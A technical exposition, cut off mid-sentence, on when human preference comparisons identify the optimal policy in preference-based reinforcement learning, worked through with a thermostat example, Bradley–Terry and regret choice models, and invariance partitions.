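# Identifying the optimal policy from preference feedback when rewards are nonlinear in observed features

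## Preferences, features and what it means to identify a policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods, which many people know as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), train an artificial agent on people's comparisons of behaviour. A person repeatedly picks the better of two short records of what the agent did. One program uses these choices to fit a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score, and a second program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe this pairing of reward estimation with policy optimisation as one class of approaches in a field that ranges from robotics to large language models.

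The methods exist because rewards are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give driving as an example. They could both drive competently, but neither felt able to specify a reward function for driving well.

Several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well, and the best behaviour under one may be poor under another. The problem is worse when the reward is nonlinear in the observed features. Comfort, for example, peaks at a middle temperature, and a model in which reward can only rise or only fall with temperature cannot reproduce that. This raises the question of when comparisons determine the best behaviour.

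### States, trajectories and returns

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is part of a trajectory. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return of a trajectory τ, written G(τ), is the sum of those numbers. Many authors also multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, a policy π has an expected return J(π), and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

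Suppose a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. The observation recorded about the room's state each hour is a temperature reading x, which is 0 for cold, 1 for comfortable and 2 for hot. The occupant's true reward for the hour is 0, 1 or 0 respectively. Policy A always holds the room at x = 1. Policy B leaves it at x = 0 or x = 2 with equal probability. To keep the arithmetic short, a trajectory lasts one hour; a 24-hour day would multiply every expected return by 24 and change nothing else.

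| Reading x | True reward | Occupancy under A | Occupancy under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cold) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 (comfortable) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (hot) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Occupancy is the expected number of times a policy visits each state. Multiplying each state's occupancy by its reward and adding up the results gives the expected return, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The same sum works in any environment (with discounted visits if the return is discounted), so a policy affects its expected return only through its occupancy. B does very badly under the true reward, but its mean temperature is ½·0 + ½·2 = 1, the same as A's.

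### Features, and two meanings of "nonlinear"

Reward models rarely work on raw observations. A feature map φ is a fixed function that turns an observation into a vector of numbers, and a linear reward model is a weighted sum of those numbers, r = w·φ, with one weight per feature. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggested features such as whether the car has just collided with another or is in the middle lane. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had language models write features as short Python functions, then used preferences to set the weights. For pandemic regulations, the features might include the fraction of the population in critical condition and the severity of the current lockdown stage.

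Linearity buys a great deal of simplicity. The return of a trajectory is w·φ summed over its steps, and w is the same at every step, so it moves outside the sum: G(τ) = w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the trajectory's total feature vector. Taking expectations over everything a policy might do gives

J(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ].

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the feature expectations of the policy. Under a linear reward model, these expectations determine the policy's expected return. If the only feature is the temperature itself, A and B both have feature expectation 1, so they have the same expected return under any reward linear in that feature.

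The word "linear" causes confusion here, because it can refer to the observation or to the parameters. Consider

r(x) = w₁x + w₂x².

This function is a parabola in temperature, so it is nonlinear in the observation, but it is linear in the weights because x² is just another column of data. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, it gives the occupant's true rewards of 0, 1, 0 at the three readings. The true reward is therefore realizable, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it.

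In a linear model, averaging two weight vectors always averages the two reward functions, but this need not hold when a model is nonlinear in its parameters. For example, let r(x) = exp(−k(x − m)²), a bump with adjustable width and a peak at an adjustable temperature m. Averaging the settings m = 0 and m = 2 gives m = 1, a single bump at the comfortable temperature, whereas averaging the two reward functions gives bumps at cold and hot. Neural networks are generally nonlinear in their parameters, but freezing all layers except the last turns one into a linear model on learned features. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) gives this construction as an example of a fixed feature map, where φ is a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed and only the final weights are learned.

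So a linear reward model can still represent a nonlinear reward if the features already capture the nonlinearity. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the general requirement that features should hold enough information to solve the problem while limiting the complexity of learning. This is sound advice, but it leaves open how much information is enough.

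### From choices to a fitted reward

To learn a reward from choices one needs a choice rule, a function that turns a difference in return into the probability of preferring one trajectory to another. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ( G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ equals ½ at zero and approaches 1 as the difference in returns grows. Two trajectories with equal returns are therefore equally likely to be preferred, and mistakes become rare when one trajectory is much better. In the thermostat example, the occupant would prefer a comfortable hour to either a cold or a hot one with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and would be equally likely to choose cold or hot when comparing those two. The occupant compares trajectories, such as a cold hour and a hot hour, rather than policies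 such as B.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. Each record in the data set holds two trajectories and a label for the preferred one, but no reward values. Maximum likelihood picks the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*). Suppose the occupant compares a comfortable hour with a cold one 1,000 times and chooses comfort 731 times. The best-fitting difference in reward is ln(731/269) ≈ 1.0, the true value. The size of the difference is inferred from how often people err, so perfectly consistent choices would reveal only its sign.

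With a linear reward model, the quantity to maximise is

Σ log σ( w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ),

summed over all comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences of feature vectors. The idea is old. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the use of a linear combination of features inside the Bradley–Terry model to Springall in 1973, the link to logistic regression to Bockenholt in 1988, and the use of splines (smooth curves joined from polynomial pieces) to De Soete and Winsberg in 1993. Curved rewards have been part of this literature for decades.

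Fitted weights can be used to choose a policy once the feature expectations are also known. *Dueling RL* (2021) covers a case where the learner knows the transition probabilities and can compute each policy's expected features μ(π) directly, so it needs preferences only to estimate w. The learner can then score every policy by w·μ(π), including policies whose trajectories nobody compared.

The sum above is concave in w, so any local maximum is also a global one. Many different weights can still fit the data equally well, because the sum depends only on differences in return, and anything that cancels in those differences has no effect on the fit. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that, in general, no unique reward function maximises the likelihood, though fixing the reward of one reference action in advance can restore uniqueness.

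### Four things one might want to identify

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind would determine it under stated assumptions. This definition excludes uncertainty from small samples and leaves only ambiguity that more data of the same kind cannot remove. How much of that ambiguity is acceptable depends on what one is trying to identify.

The most demanding target is to identify the weights themselves. If the thermostat has three features, one indicator each for cold, comfortable and hot, the true weights might be 0, 1 and 0. The weights 7, 8 and 7 add 7 to the reward of every hour, so comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot distinguish them from the true weights.

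Few people would mind, which suggests asking only for the reward function up to harmless changes. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless. So is potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where h is any function of the state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state, which no policy can influence. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that rewards related in this way stay equivalent even when the environment's dynamics change. The constant of 7 is harmless for the thermostat because every trajectory has the same length, but it would matter in a task that can end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If that reward is shifted to +1, the optimal policy is to avoid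 the goal forever.

Identifying how all policies rank by expected return in one particular environment is less demanding still. Suppose the thermostat has only two actions: A, which holds x = 1, and B, which lands on cold or hot with equal chance. A reward of −1 for cold, 1 for comfortable and 1 for hot is wrong about hot rooms. But it gives A an expected return of 1 and B a return of 0, as the true reward does, because the errors for cold and hot cancel in the average. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites the general result that two rewards order all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, which, as in this example, shifts reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. S′-redistribution is only sure to preserve the ranking while the outcome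 probabilities stay the same. If a new heater can hold x = 2, the faulty reward gives that action the same return as A.

The least demanding target is the set of optimal policies. Suppose the thermostat can now hold any of the three readings, and the fitted reward is 0 for cold, 1 for comfortable and 0.9 for hot. An always-hot room scores 0.9, while a room that is comfortable four hours in five and cold in the fifth scores 0.8. Their true returns are 0 and 0.8, so the fitted reward ranks them in the wrong order. Holding x = 1 still scores highest, so the fitted reward gives the correct optimal policy.

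This last target usually matters most, because people deploy a policy and use the reward function only to find it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) build on this observation in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, comparing the changes in reward that cannot be detected from a data source with those that an application can tolerate. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable when every reward that best fits unlimited, exhaustive comparisons has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward. Deployment requires slightly less, only that every policy optimal for the fitted reward is also optimal for the true one. Abbeel and Ng likewise put the policy first in learning from an expert's demonstrations, where their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance without necessarily recovering the expert's reward.

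Identifying the optimal policy is not always enough. Training algorithms often stop short of the optimum, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may then be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies. With the fitted reward 0, 1, 0.9, for example, a training run that stopped at the second-best policy could leave the room permanently hot. Reusing the reward in another building also requires more than the optimal policies of this one. Skalse and Abate (2024) emphasise in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the aim is to study what people actually want, the inferred preferences themselves have to be accurate. The thermostat example only requires establishing that A is better than B.

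### What can stand in the way

Even that can fail, for four reasons. They are easy to confuse because each can lead to a reward that fits the available choices and a policy that nobody wanted.

- Choice rule: people may not choose by the logistic function of summed reward, and Knox and colleagues argue that they respond instead to how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions.
- Model class: the reward model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters makes it true, as when a weighted sum has only the temperature x to work with and comfort peaks in the middle.
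- Coverage: the data may lack the comparisons that matter, and the Bradley–Terry model identifies reward differences only where comparisons exist, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses, so a data set without a single hot hour leaves the reward of heat open.
- Missing variables: the true reward may depend on something that the observations omit, a possibility that *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) includes in its causal diagram of the problem, and which for the thermostat might be humidity.

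## What unlimited comparisons reveal about a reward of any shape

Suppose for now that all four obstacles are absent. The occupant chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, the fitted reward can be any function, every pair of trajectories can be compared without limit, and the records include everything the true reward depends on. The comparisons then determine the best policy whatever shape the reward has, and the proof takes a few lines.

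### From choice probabilities to a ranking of policies

Let p be the probability that the occupant prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂. With unlimited repetitions, the share of choices that go to τ₁ converges to p, so we can treat p as known. The Bradley–Terry formula gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = G(τ₁) − G(τ₂). It follows that p / (1 − p) = e^d, and taking logarithms gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = G(τ₁) − G(τ₂).

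The left-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. Now pick any trajectory τ₀ as a reference and give each trajectory τ a score Ĝ(τ), the log-odds of preferring τ to τ₀. By the equation above, Ĝ(τ) = G(τ) − G(τ₀). The score differs from the true return by the same constant for every trajectory, so the expected score of a policy π is

E[ Ĝ(τ) ] = J(π) − G(τ₀).

Every policy loses the same amount, so their order stays the same. The policy with the highest expected score is therefore optimal under the true reward.

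In the thermostat example, the choice probability of 0.731 gives a comfortable hour log-odds of 1 against either a cold or a hot one. The log-odds of cold against hot are 0. With the cold hour as reference, the scores are 0 for cold, 1 for comfortable and 0 for hot. Policy A has an expected score of 1 and policy B has 0, so A is better.

None of these steps involves features or weights. Each trajectory gets its own score, so a reward that peaks in the middle is as easy to recover as one that rises steadily. The return also doesn't have to be a sum of hourly rewards. If the occupant cared only about the longest unbroken spell of comfort in a day, the log-odds would still give the value of each day up to a constant, and the policies would be ranked correctly.

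Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) briefly explain why in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a paper mainly about evaluators who see only part of what happened. The logistic function is one-to-one, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. Their formula also multiplies the difference by a positive number β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. If β is unknown, the log-odds give every difference multiplied by the same unknown positive number, which also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

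Comparisons between trajectories that begin in the same state are also enough to identify the optimal policy. The unknown constant may then vary with the starting state, but policies don't influence where they start, so the constant still shifts every policy's average return by the same amount.

Skalse and colleagues stress that results of this kind rely heavily on infinite data and on the exact form of the noise. For example, a 24-hour day of constant comfort earns 24 more reward than a day of constant cold, so an occupant who follows the Bradley–Terry rule would choose the cold day about once in 26 billion comparisons, which is too rare to estimate directly. A learner could instead compare days that differ in a single hour, find log-odds of 1 each time, and add up the 24 differences. How many comparisons this would take in practice is a separate question.

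### When data are good enough for a purpose

The proof leaves one constant undetermined, but the constant doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues generalise this observation into a test for any kind of data and any use of the reward.

They model a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate in unlimited quantity. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can tell R₁ from R₂. The data source therefore sorts all possible rewards into groups, with every reward in a group producing identical data. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the invariance partition of f. An application, such as computing the optimal policies, is likewise a function g of the reward and has a partition of its own. The data suffice for the application when

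f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, each group of rewards that the data cannot separate has to lie inside a single group that the application treats alike.

For one-hour trajectories, a thermostat reward is three numbers (a, b, c) for cold, comfortable and hot. Unlimited comparisons determine b − a and c − a, so each group of rewards that they cannot distinguish consists of one triple and all its shifts (a + k, b + k, c + k). Suppose the data are used to choose between policy A, which has return b, and policy B, which has return (a + c)/2. Adding k changes both returns by k, so the better policy stays the same and the data suffice to identify it. If people only compared cold with hot, the data would determine only c − a. The rewards (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) would then be in the same group, although A is better under the first and B under the second.

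Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from the choices is at least as ambiguous as the choices themselves, so processing the data cannot help in such a case. They also show that combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone if each settles something the other leaves open. Adding comparisons of cold with comfortable would fill the gap here. Drago and colleagues take the same approach to comparisons that involve several objectives at once. They first work out which rewards produce identical choice probabilities, then ask what one can still guarantee.

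### What whole trajectories leave open

The log-odds give the return of each trajectory, but different reward functions can produce the same returns. Potential shaping accounts for most of this freedom. Written out in full, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s).

where the potential h is zero wherever an episode has ended. Every return then falls by h(s₀), the potential of the starting state. If h has the same value k in every possible starting state, all comparisons stay as they were. Skalse and colleagues call this k-initial potential shaping.

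They prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible whole trajectories from the starting states determine the reward up to k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions, but no further. A mask means that the reward may take any values on certain transitions, here the ones that no trajectory from a starting state can contain.

These are the only changes to the reward that comparisons cannot detect. To see why, suppose the returns under R and R′ differ by the same constant k on every trajectory. Take a reachable state s and two continuations from it, and precede both with the same path to s. The full returns differ by k in both cases, and the shared path contributes equally to each difference, so the return from s onwards under R minus that under R′ must be the same for both continuations. Call this difference h(s). One step from s to s′ gives h(s) = R −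 R′ + γh(s′), which rearranges to R′ = R + γh(s′) − h(s), the formula for potential shaping.

Suppose the thermostat runs for two hours without discounting, always starting from the same state. Let h be 5 if the room is hot at the end of the first hour and 0 otherwise. If the room is hot at that point, the first hour's reward rises by 5 and the second hour's reward falls by 5.

| Two hours | True rewards | Shaped rewards | Return under either |
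|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, comfortable | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Hot, comfortable | 0, 1 | 5, −4 | 1 |
| Hot, hot | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | 0 |

Comparisons of whole two-hour trajectories cannot distinguish the two rewards, and both lead to the same policy. But anyone who read the shaped reward as a description of the occupant would conclude that the occupant loves a hot first hour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that preference optimisation is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, suggests either imposing a normalisation or interpreting the fitted reward only through the comparisons and rankings it induces.

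Restricting the reward can remove some of this freedom. If each hour's reward may depend only on that hour's temperature, a comfortable hour cannot be worth 1 in one row and −4 in another, so this shaping is impossible. Skalse and colleagues point out that restricting what a reward may depend on can reduce the ambiguity but not increase it, and suggest that requiring the reward to be linear in a feature vector may have a similar effect. Such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

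Comparing fragments of trajectories leaves even less ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare all possible fragments, of every length and from every state, their choices determine the reward of every transition except impossible ones. The proof compares one step with a fragment of no steps, which has a return of 0. The log-odds of preferring the step are its reward times β, where β is assumed known. In the table, a hot first hour has a true reward of 0, so the occupant would choose it over the empty fragment half the time. Under the shaped reward, they would choose it with probability σ(5) ≈ 0.99. However, it is hard to imagine asking a person whether they would rather see a hot hour or nothing.

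### Using the reward somewhere else

The remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is optimal in the environment where people made the comparisons. Potential shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and rewards on unreachable transitions do not affect any policy's return. If the environment changes, the ambiguity can affect which policy is optimal.

Potential shaping remains harmless if only the transition probabilities change, but not if the discount factor does. If someone plans with the shaped rewards from the table and γ = 0.5, a hot hour followed by a comfortable one scores 5 − 2 = 3, while two comfortable hours score 1.5. Under the true reward, these sequences score 0.5 and 1.5, so the planner picks the worse sequence.

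A mask can fail when new states become reachable. If an old heater cannot warm the room beyond x = 1, no trajectory contains a hot hour, so a fitted reward of 100 for heat does no harm. The same reward would do a great deal of harm if someone installed a heater that could warm the room further.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger negative result for data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. S′-redistribution shifts reward among an action's possible outcomes while preserving the average. If some actions have different outcome probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give those actions any expected rewards at all in the new one. This is possible because two different probability distributions over outcomes impose two independent equations on the rewards, and these always have a solution.

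This result largely does not apply to Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories, because they show the outcomes separately. The reward (−1, 1, 1) gives A and B their correct returns only because its errors for cold and hot cancel. Under that reward, the occupant would prefer hot to cold with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The true probability is 0.5, so the comparisons rule this reward out. Observing which of the two actions an expert takes would not. For data that cannot rule out such rewards, Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments.

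### What equal-length segments hide

People usually judge short segments, and Knox and colleagues assume that both segments in a comparison have the same number of steps. They call the sum of rewards over a segment its partial return. Even if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule applied to partial returns, comparisons of equal-length segments can fail to determine the best policy.

Suppose the thermostat can end the episode after any hour, up to a maximum of three, with no reward after the end. Under the true reward, the best policy is to run for three comfortable hours, for a return of 3. Subtracting 2 from every hourly reward gives −2 for cold, −1 for comfortable and −2 for hot. Each extra hour now lowers the return by at least 1, so the best policy is to provide one comfortable hour and stop. But the subtraction lowers the return of every n-hour segment by 2n, so the difference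 between two such segments and every choice probability stay the same. Comparisons between equal-length segments therefore cannot determine whether the learner should keep the room comfortable or shut down as soon as possible.

This does not contradict the theorems on whole trajectories and fragments, because they allow the two sides of a comparison to differ in length. A comfortable three-hour episode earns 2 more than a comfortable one-hour episode under the true reward and 2 less under the shifted one. The occupant would choose the longer episode with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so repeating this one comparison often enough distinguishes the two rewards.

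Knox and colleagues ran into the problem in grid worlds where episodes could end early. Without a stopgap fix, the partial-return model performed catastrophically on both synthetic and human preferences. They suspect that the common practice of forcing every task to a fixed length is partly a response to this.

Comparing segments of length one also cannot reveal the discount factor, because a single step has no later rewards to discount and its partial return is the same for every γ. One-hour comparisons would give the thermostat the correct rewards of 0, 1 and 0, but would not determine whether one comfortable hour followed by two cold ones is better than one cold hour followed by two comfortable ones. The returns are 1 and γ + γ², so the second sequence is better if γ is 0.9 and worse if it is 0.5. Two-hour segments would reveal γ, since the return for comfort followed by cold exceeds the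 return for cold followed by comfort by 1 − γ. If the designer already knows the discount factor, as Skalse and colleagues assume, it does not need to be recovered. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known work on fine-tuning language models uses segments of length one. They also use an example with a safe and a risky action to prove that partial return can fail when choices contain no noise.

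### Choosing by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by the quality of its decisions. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s under an optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a in s and behaving optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

Σ ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ),

summed over its steps. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. Their choice rule is the logistic function again, now applied to the difference in regret, so that the segment with less regret is more likely to win.

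They illustrate the rule with a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one segment, the car heads for the wall, and the segment ends just before it crashes. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return ranks the car that is about to crash higher, because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far. Regret ranks the car that escaped higher, as most people presumably would.

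Regret also does not depend on how a random outcome turns out. Suppose the thermostat has a third action, C, which makes the room comfortable or hot with equal probability. Its expected reward is ½, so its regret is ½ even when the room ends up comfortable. An occupant who judges by partial return would be indifferent between a comfortable hour under A and one under C, but an occupant who judges by regret would prefer A with probability σ(½) ≈ 0.62.

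The proof that regret identifies the optimal policies differs from the log-odds argument. Suppose every pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely often, and the learner may choose any reward function and discount factor. The best-fitting choice then reproduces all the preference probabilities, and so ranks the segments by regret in the true order. The top-ranked segments are those with zero regret, which are exactly the ones made up of optimal actions. They therefore determine which actions are optimal in each state, and so the set of optimal policies. The proof doesn't require the logistic function or any noise, only that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and each of two equally good segments half the time.

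Under this rule, comparisons can also identify the constant in the early-stopping example, because zero regret is a fixed reference point and partial return has none. Two comfortable one-hour segments from the start of the episode, one that continues and one that ends the episode, have equal partial returns under either reward. Under the true reward, stopping has a regret of 2 and continuing has none, so the occupant prefers to continue with probability 0.88. Under the shifted reward, continuing has a regret of 1 and stopping has none, so that probability falls to 0.27.

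Choices made by regret cannot separate the outcomes of a single action, because they depend on the reward only through Q*, which S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. A cold hour and a hot hour under B therefore have the same regret, and the faulty reward (−1, 1, 1) passes every test when A and B are the only actions. Data of this kind can identify the best policy here but, by the negative result on changed environments, offer no guarantee once an action's outcome probabilities change.

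### What regret asks of people

The rule assumes that people recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible where people have less expertise, and that people would also have to prefer a sound decision to a lucky outcome. *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for learning from segment preferences without fitting a reward, similarly objects that evaluators would have to know or estimate how each action compares with the optimum. It proposes a model between partial return and regret, arguing that people can extrapolate from what they have just watched.

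Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, extend the objection. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and prefers a segment that moves left because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. A learner that has a correct map of the grid, and assumes the person has it too, will infer that the left edge itself carries a large reward, when the person was only mistaken about the grid.

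Their alternative scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards collected plus a value V for the state where the segment ends. V represents what the person expects to happen next, rightly or wrongly. The learner fits V alongside the reward, so the mistaken belief ends up in V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if people judge segments by the future they imagine following, then whenever a reward and V together reproduce all these preferences, the reward ranks infinite futures as the person would. They assume that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over such futures, and that the effects of the starting point eventually fade in the imagined future. If people instead choose by partial return, the model still recovers a suitable reward, since V can be zero. The theorem does not address early stopping, because trajectories in this setting never end.

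The evidence on how people choose favours regret over partial return. Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare segments from a delivery task on a grid, where the reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted their preferences better, and the rewards fitted with it led to better policies. However, every action in this task had a certain outcome, so good decisions and good prospects always coincided, and we cannot tell from the data which of the two people were judging.

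The rule people use to choose also depends partly on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards particular rules without changing what they wanted. Showing people the calculated regret or partial return brought their choices close to the corresponding rule, and so did training them to follow it. Showing these values requires already knowing the reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Training is practical, but when people had to apply the trained rule to a new task in a follow-up experiment, it produced no conformance to one of the rules, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some rules in some settings.

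Knox and colleagues point out that the partial-return and regret rules give identical probabilities for whole trajectories if outcomes are certain and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. The regret of each is then V*(s₀) minus its return, and the V*(s₀) cancels. For segments, when outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the negative regret of a single step is R + V*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward after potential shaping with h = V*. A learner that mistook regret for partial return would fit this shaped reward, which has the right optimal policies. With segments of equal length, it would still face the problem of the unknown constant.

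Both proofs that the optimal policy can be identified, one using returns and the other using regret, allow the fitted reward to be any function of the state, the action and the next state. Neither proof would be simpler if comfort rose steadily with temperature, so a nonlinear reward is not by itself an obstacle under these conditions.

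## What the order of preferences reveals when the choice rule is unknown

The log-odds calculation works only if people sometimes make mistakes and we know the formula that links the frequency of mistakes to the difference in return. Suppose instead that the occupant always picks the trajectory with the higher return. Then even unlimited comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories from worst to best.

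If F is any strictly increasing function, replacing every return G(τ) with F(G(τ)) preserves the order of the returns, and therefore every choice. For example, returns of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choices as returns of 0, 1 and 100. Economists call a score ordinal if it is fixed only up to a strictly increasing transformation, and cardinal if it is fixed up to an added constant and a positive factor.

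Noisy choices alone do not make the score cardinal. If the occupant follows the Bradley–Terry rule applied to F(G) rather than G, the log-odds recover F(G), so a learner who does not know F can still recover only the order of the returns.

### When an order is enough

If every action has only one possible outcome and the agent always starts in the same state, the best policy is the one that produces the top-ranked trajectory, whatever F is. If outcomes or starting states are random, a policy has to be judged by an average over the trajectories it can produce, and F can change which policy has the higher average.

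The order of preferences is still enough in the original thermostat example. Its one-hour trajectories have only two possible returns, a when the room is cold or hot and a higher value b when it is comfortable. A policy that makes the room comfortable with probability p has expected return a + p(b − a), which rises with p for any b above a. So the preferences of an occupant who never errs reveal that policy A is better than policy B. More generally, an order determines which of two policies is better exactly when one of them is at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed each level of return.

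With a third level, the order of preferences no longer always determines the optimal policy. Suppose the occupant minds cold less than heat, so a cold hour is worth some c between 0 and 1, and the heater can no longer hold the room at x = 1. The thermostat can either hold x = 0, for a return of c, or use action C, which makes the room comfortable or hot with equal chance, for an expected return of ½. Holding the room cold is better if c is 0.6 and worse if c is 0.4, but in both cases the occupant prefers comfortable to cold and cold to hot.

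### The safe action and the risky one

The safe-or-risky example of Knox and colleagues works the same way. An agent starts in a state with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives either a positive reward r_win or a reward of −10, with equal probability. The episode then yields no further reward.

| | r_win = 9 | r_win = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of outcomes | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |
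| Return of the safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Expected return of the risky action | ½·9 − ½·10 = −0.5 | ½·11 − ½·10 = 0.5 |
| Optimal action | safe | risky |

A person who compares outcomes prefers a win to a safe result and a safe result to a loss, whether r_win is 9, 11 or a million. If the true value is 11, a fitted value of 9 reproduces every recorded choice and reaches the lowest possible training loss, but it leads to the wrong action. More comparisons of the same outcomes cannot distinguish the two values.

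Under the regret rule, the order of preferences reveals which action is better. When r_win is 11, a person who chooses by regret without noise prefers both the win and the loss to the safe result, since both came from the better action. When r_win is 9, the same person prefers the safe result to both. Knox and colleagues point out that regret computed from the observed outcome, without averaging over the possible outcomes, is as uninformative here as partial return.

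Knox and colleagues also give a counterexample in which nothing is random. In a version with simple numbers, an agent can leave a state directly, for a reward of −10, or by a detour of two steps worth −4 each. The detour is better because its total reward is −8. If each of its steps were worth −6, the total would be −12 and the direct exit would be better. A person who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so the order of single steps doesn't determine which route is better. Comparing whole routes would, but they show how to build such a task for segments of any fixed length.

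### Mistakes as a measure of distance

Getting from an order to a policy therefore requires a scale. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1960) describes three situations that supply one: choices between gambles, choices that are themselves random, and options made up of independent factors.

Random choice is the case closest to Bradley–Terry. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a person would choose the safe result over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if r_win is 9, and about once in 59,900 if it is 11. The same person would choose a loss over the safe result about once in 22,000 comparisons. The risky action is better exactly when the person chooses the safe result over a win less often than they choose a loss over the safe result.

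That last comparison does not depend on the logistic formula. It works for any rule, known or unknown, in which the probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference in return and rises strictly with it. Such choices reveal which of two differences is larger, which is enough to find the optimal action for a gamble with equal chances, but not always for other gambles. If the risky action won with probability 0.55, it would be optimal for any r_win above about 8.2. The optimal action would then differ between r_win = 8 and r_win = 9, but the order of the differences would be the same because both values are below 10. To distinguish these cases, the learner would need more outcomes to compare, or the exact formula.

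Assuming the wrong choice rule can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3, and the occupant's noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The occupant prefers 1 to 0 in 84.1% of comparisons and 3 to 1 in 97.7%. A learner that assumes the logistic rule converts these percentages into return differences of 1.67 and 3.76, which exaggerates the second difference relative to the first. It then ranks a gamble with a 32% chance of the best trajectory and a 68% chance of the worst above the certainty of the middle one, even though the gamble's true expected return is 0.96 and the middle trajectory's return is 1.

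In this case the mistake is detectable from the data. Under the logistic rule, the log-odds of the best trajectory against the worst should be 1.67 + 3.76 = 5.43, but they are about 6.6. If nobody had compared these two trajectories, the logistic rule would have fitted the data perfectly.

### Comparing gambles

A more direct remedy is to ask about the gamble itself. One noiseless choice between the two actions, with their probabilities stated, reveals which is better. If the person maximises expected return, varying the probability p of a win until they are indifferent between the two actions also determines r_win exactly. Indifference occurs when p·r_win = 10(1 − p), so p = 10/(10 + r_win), which is 0.526 for a reward of 9 and 0.476 for 11.

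Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1947 gives the general conditions. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, state it for probability distributions over trajectories. It requires four properties:
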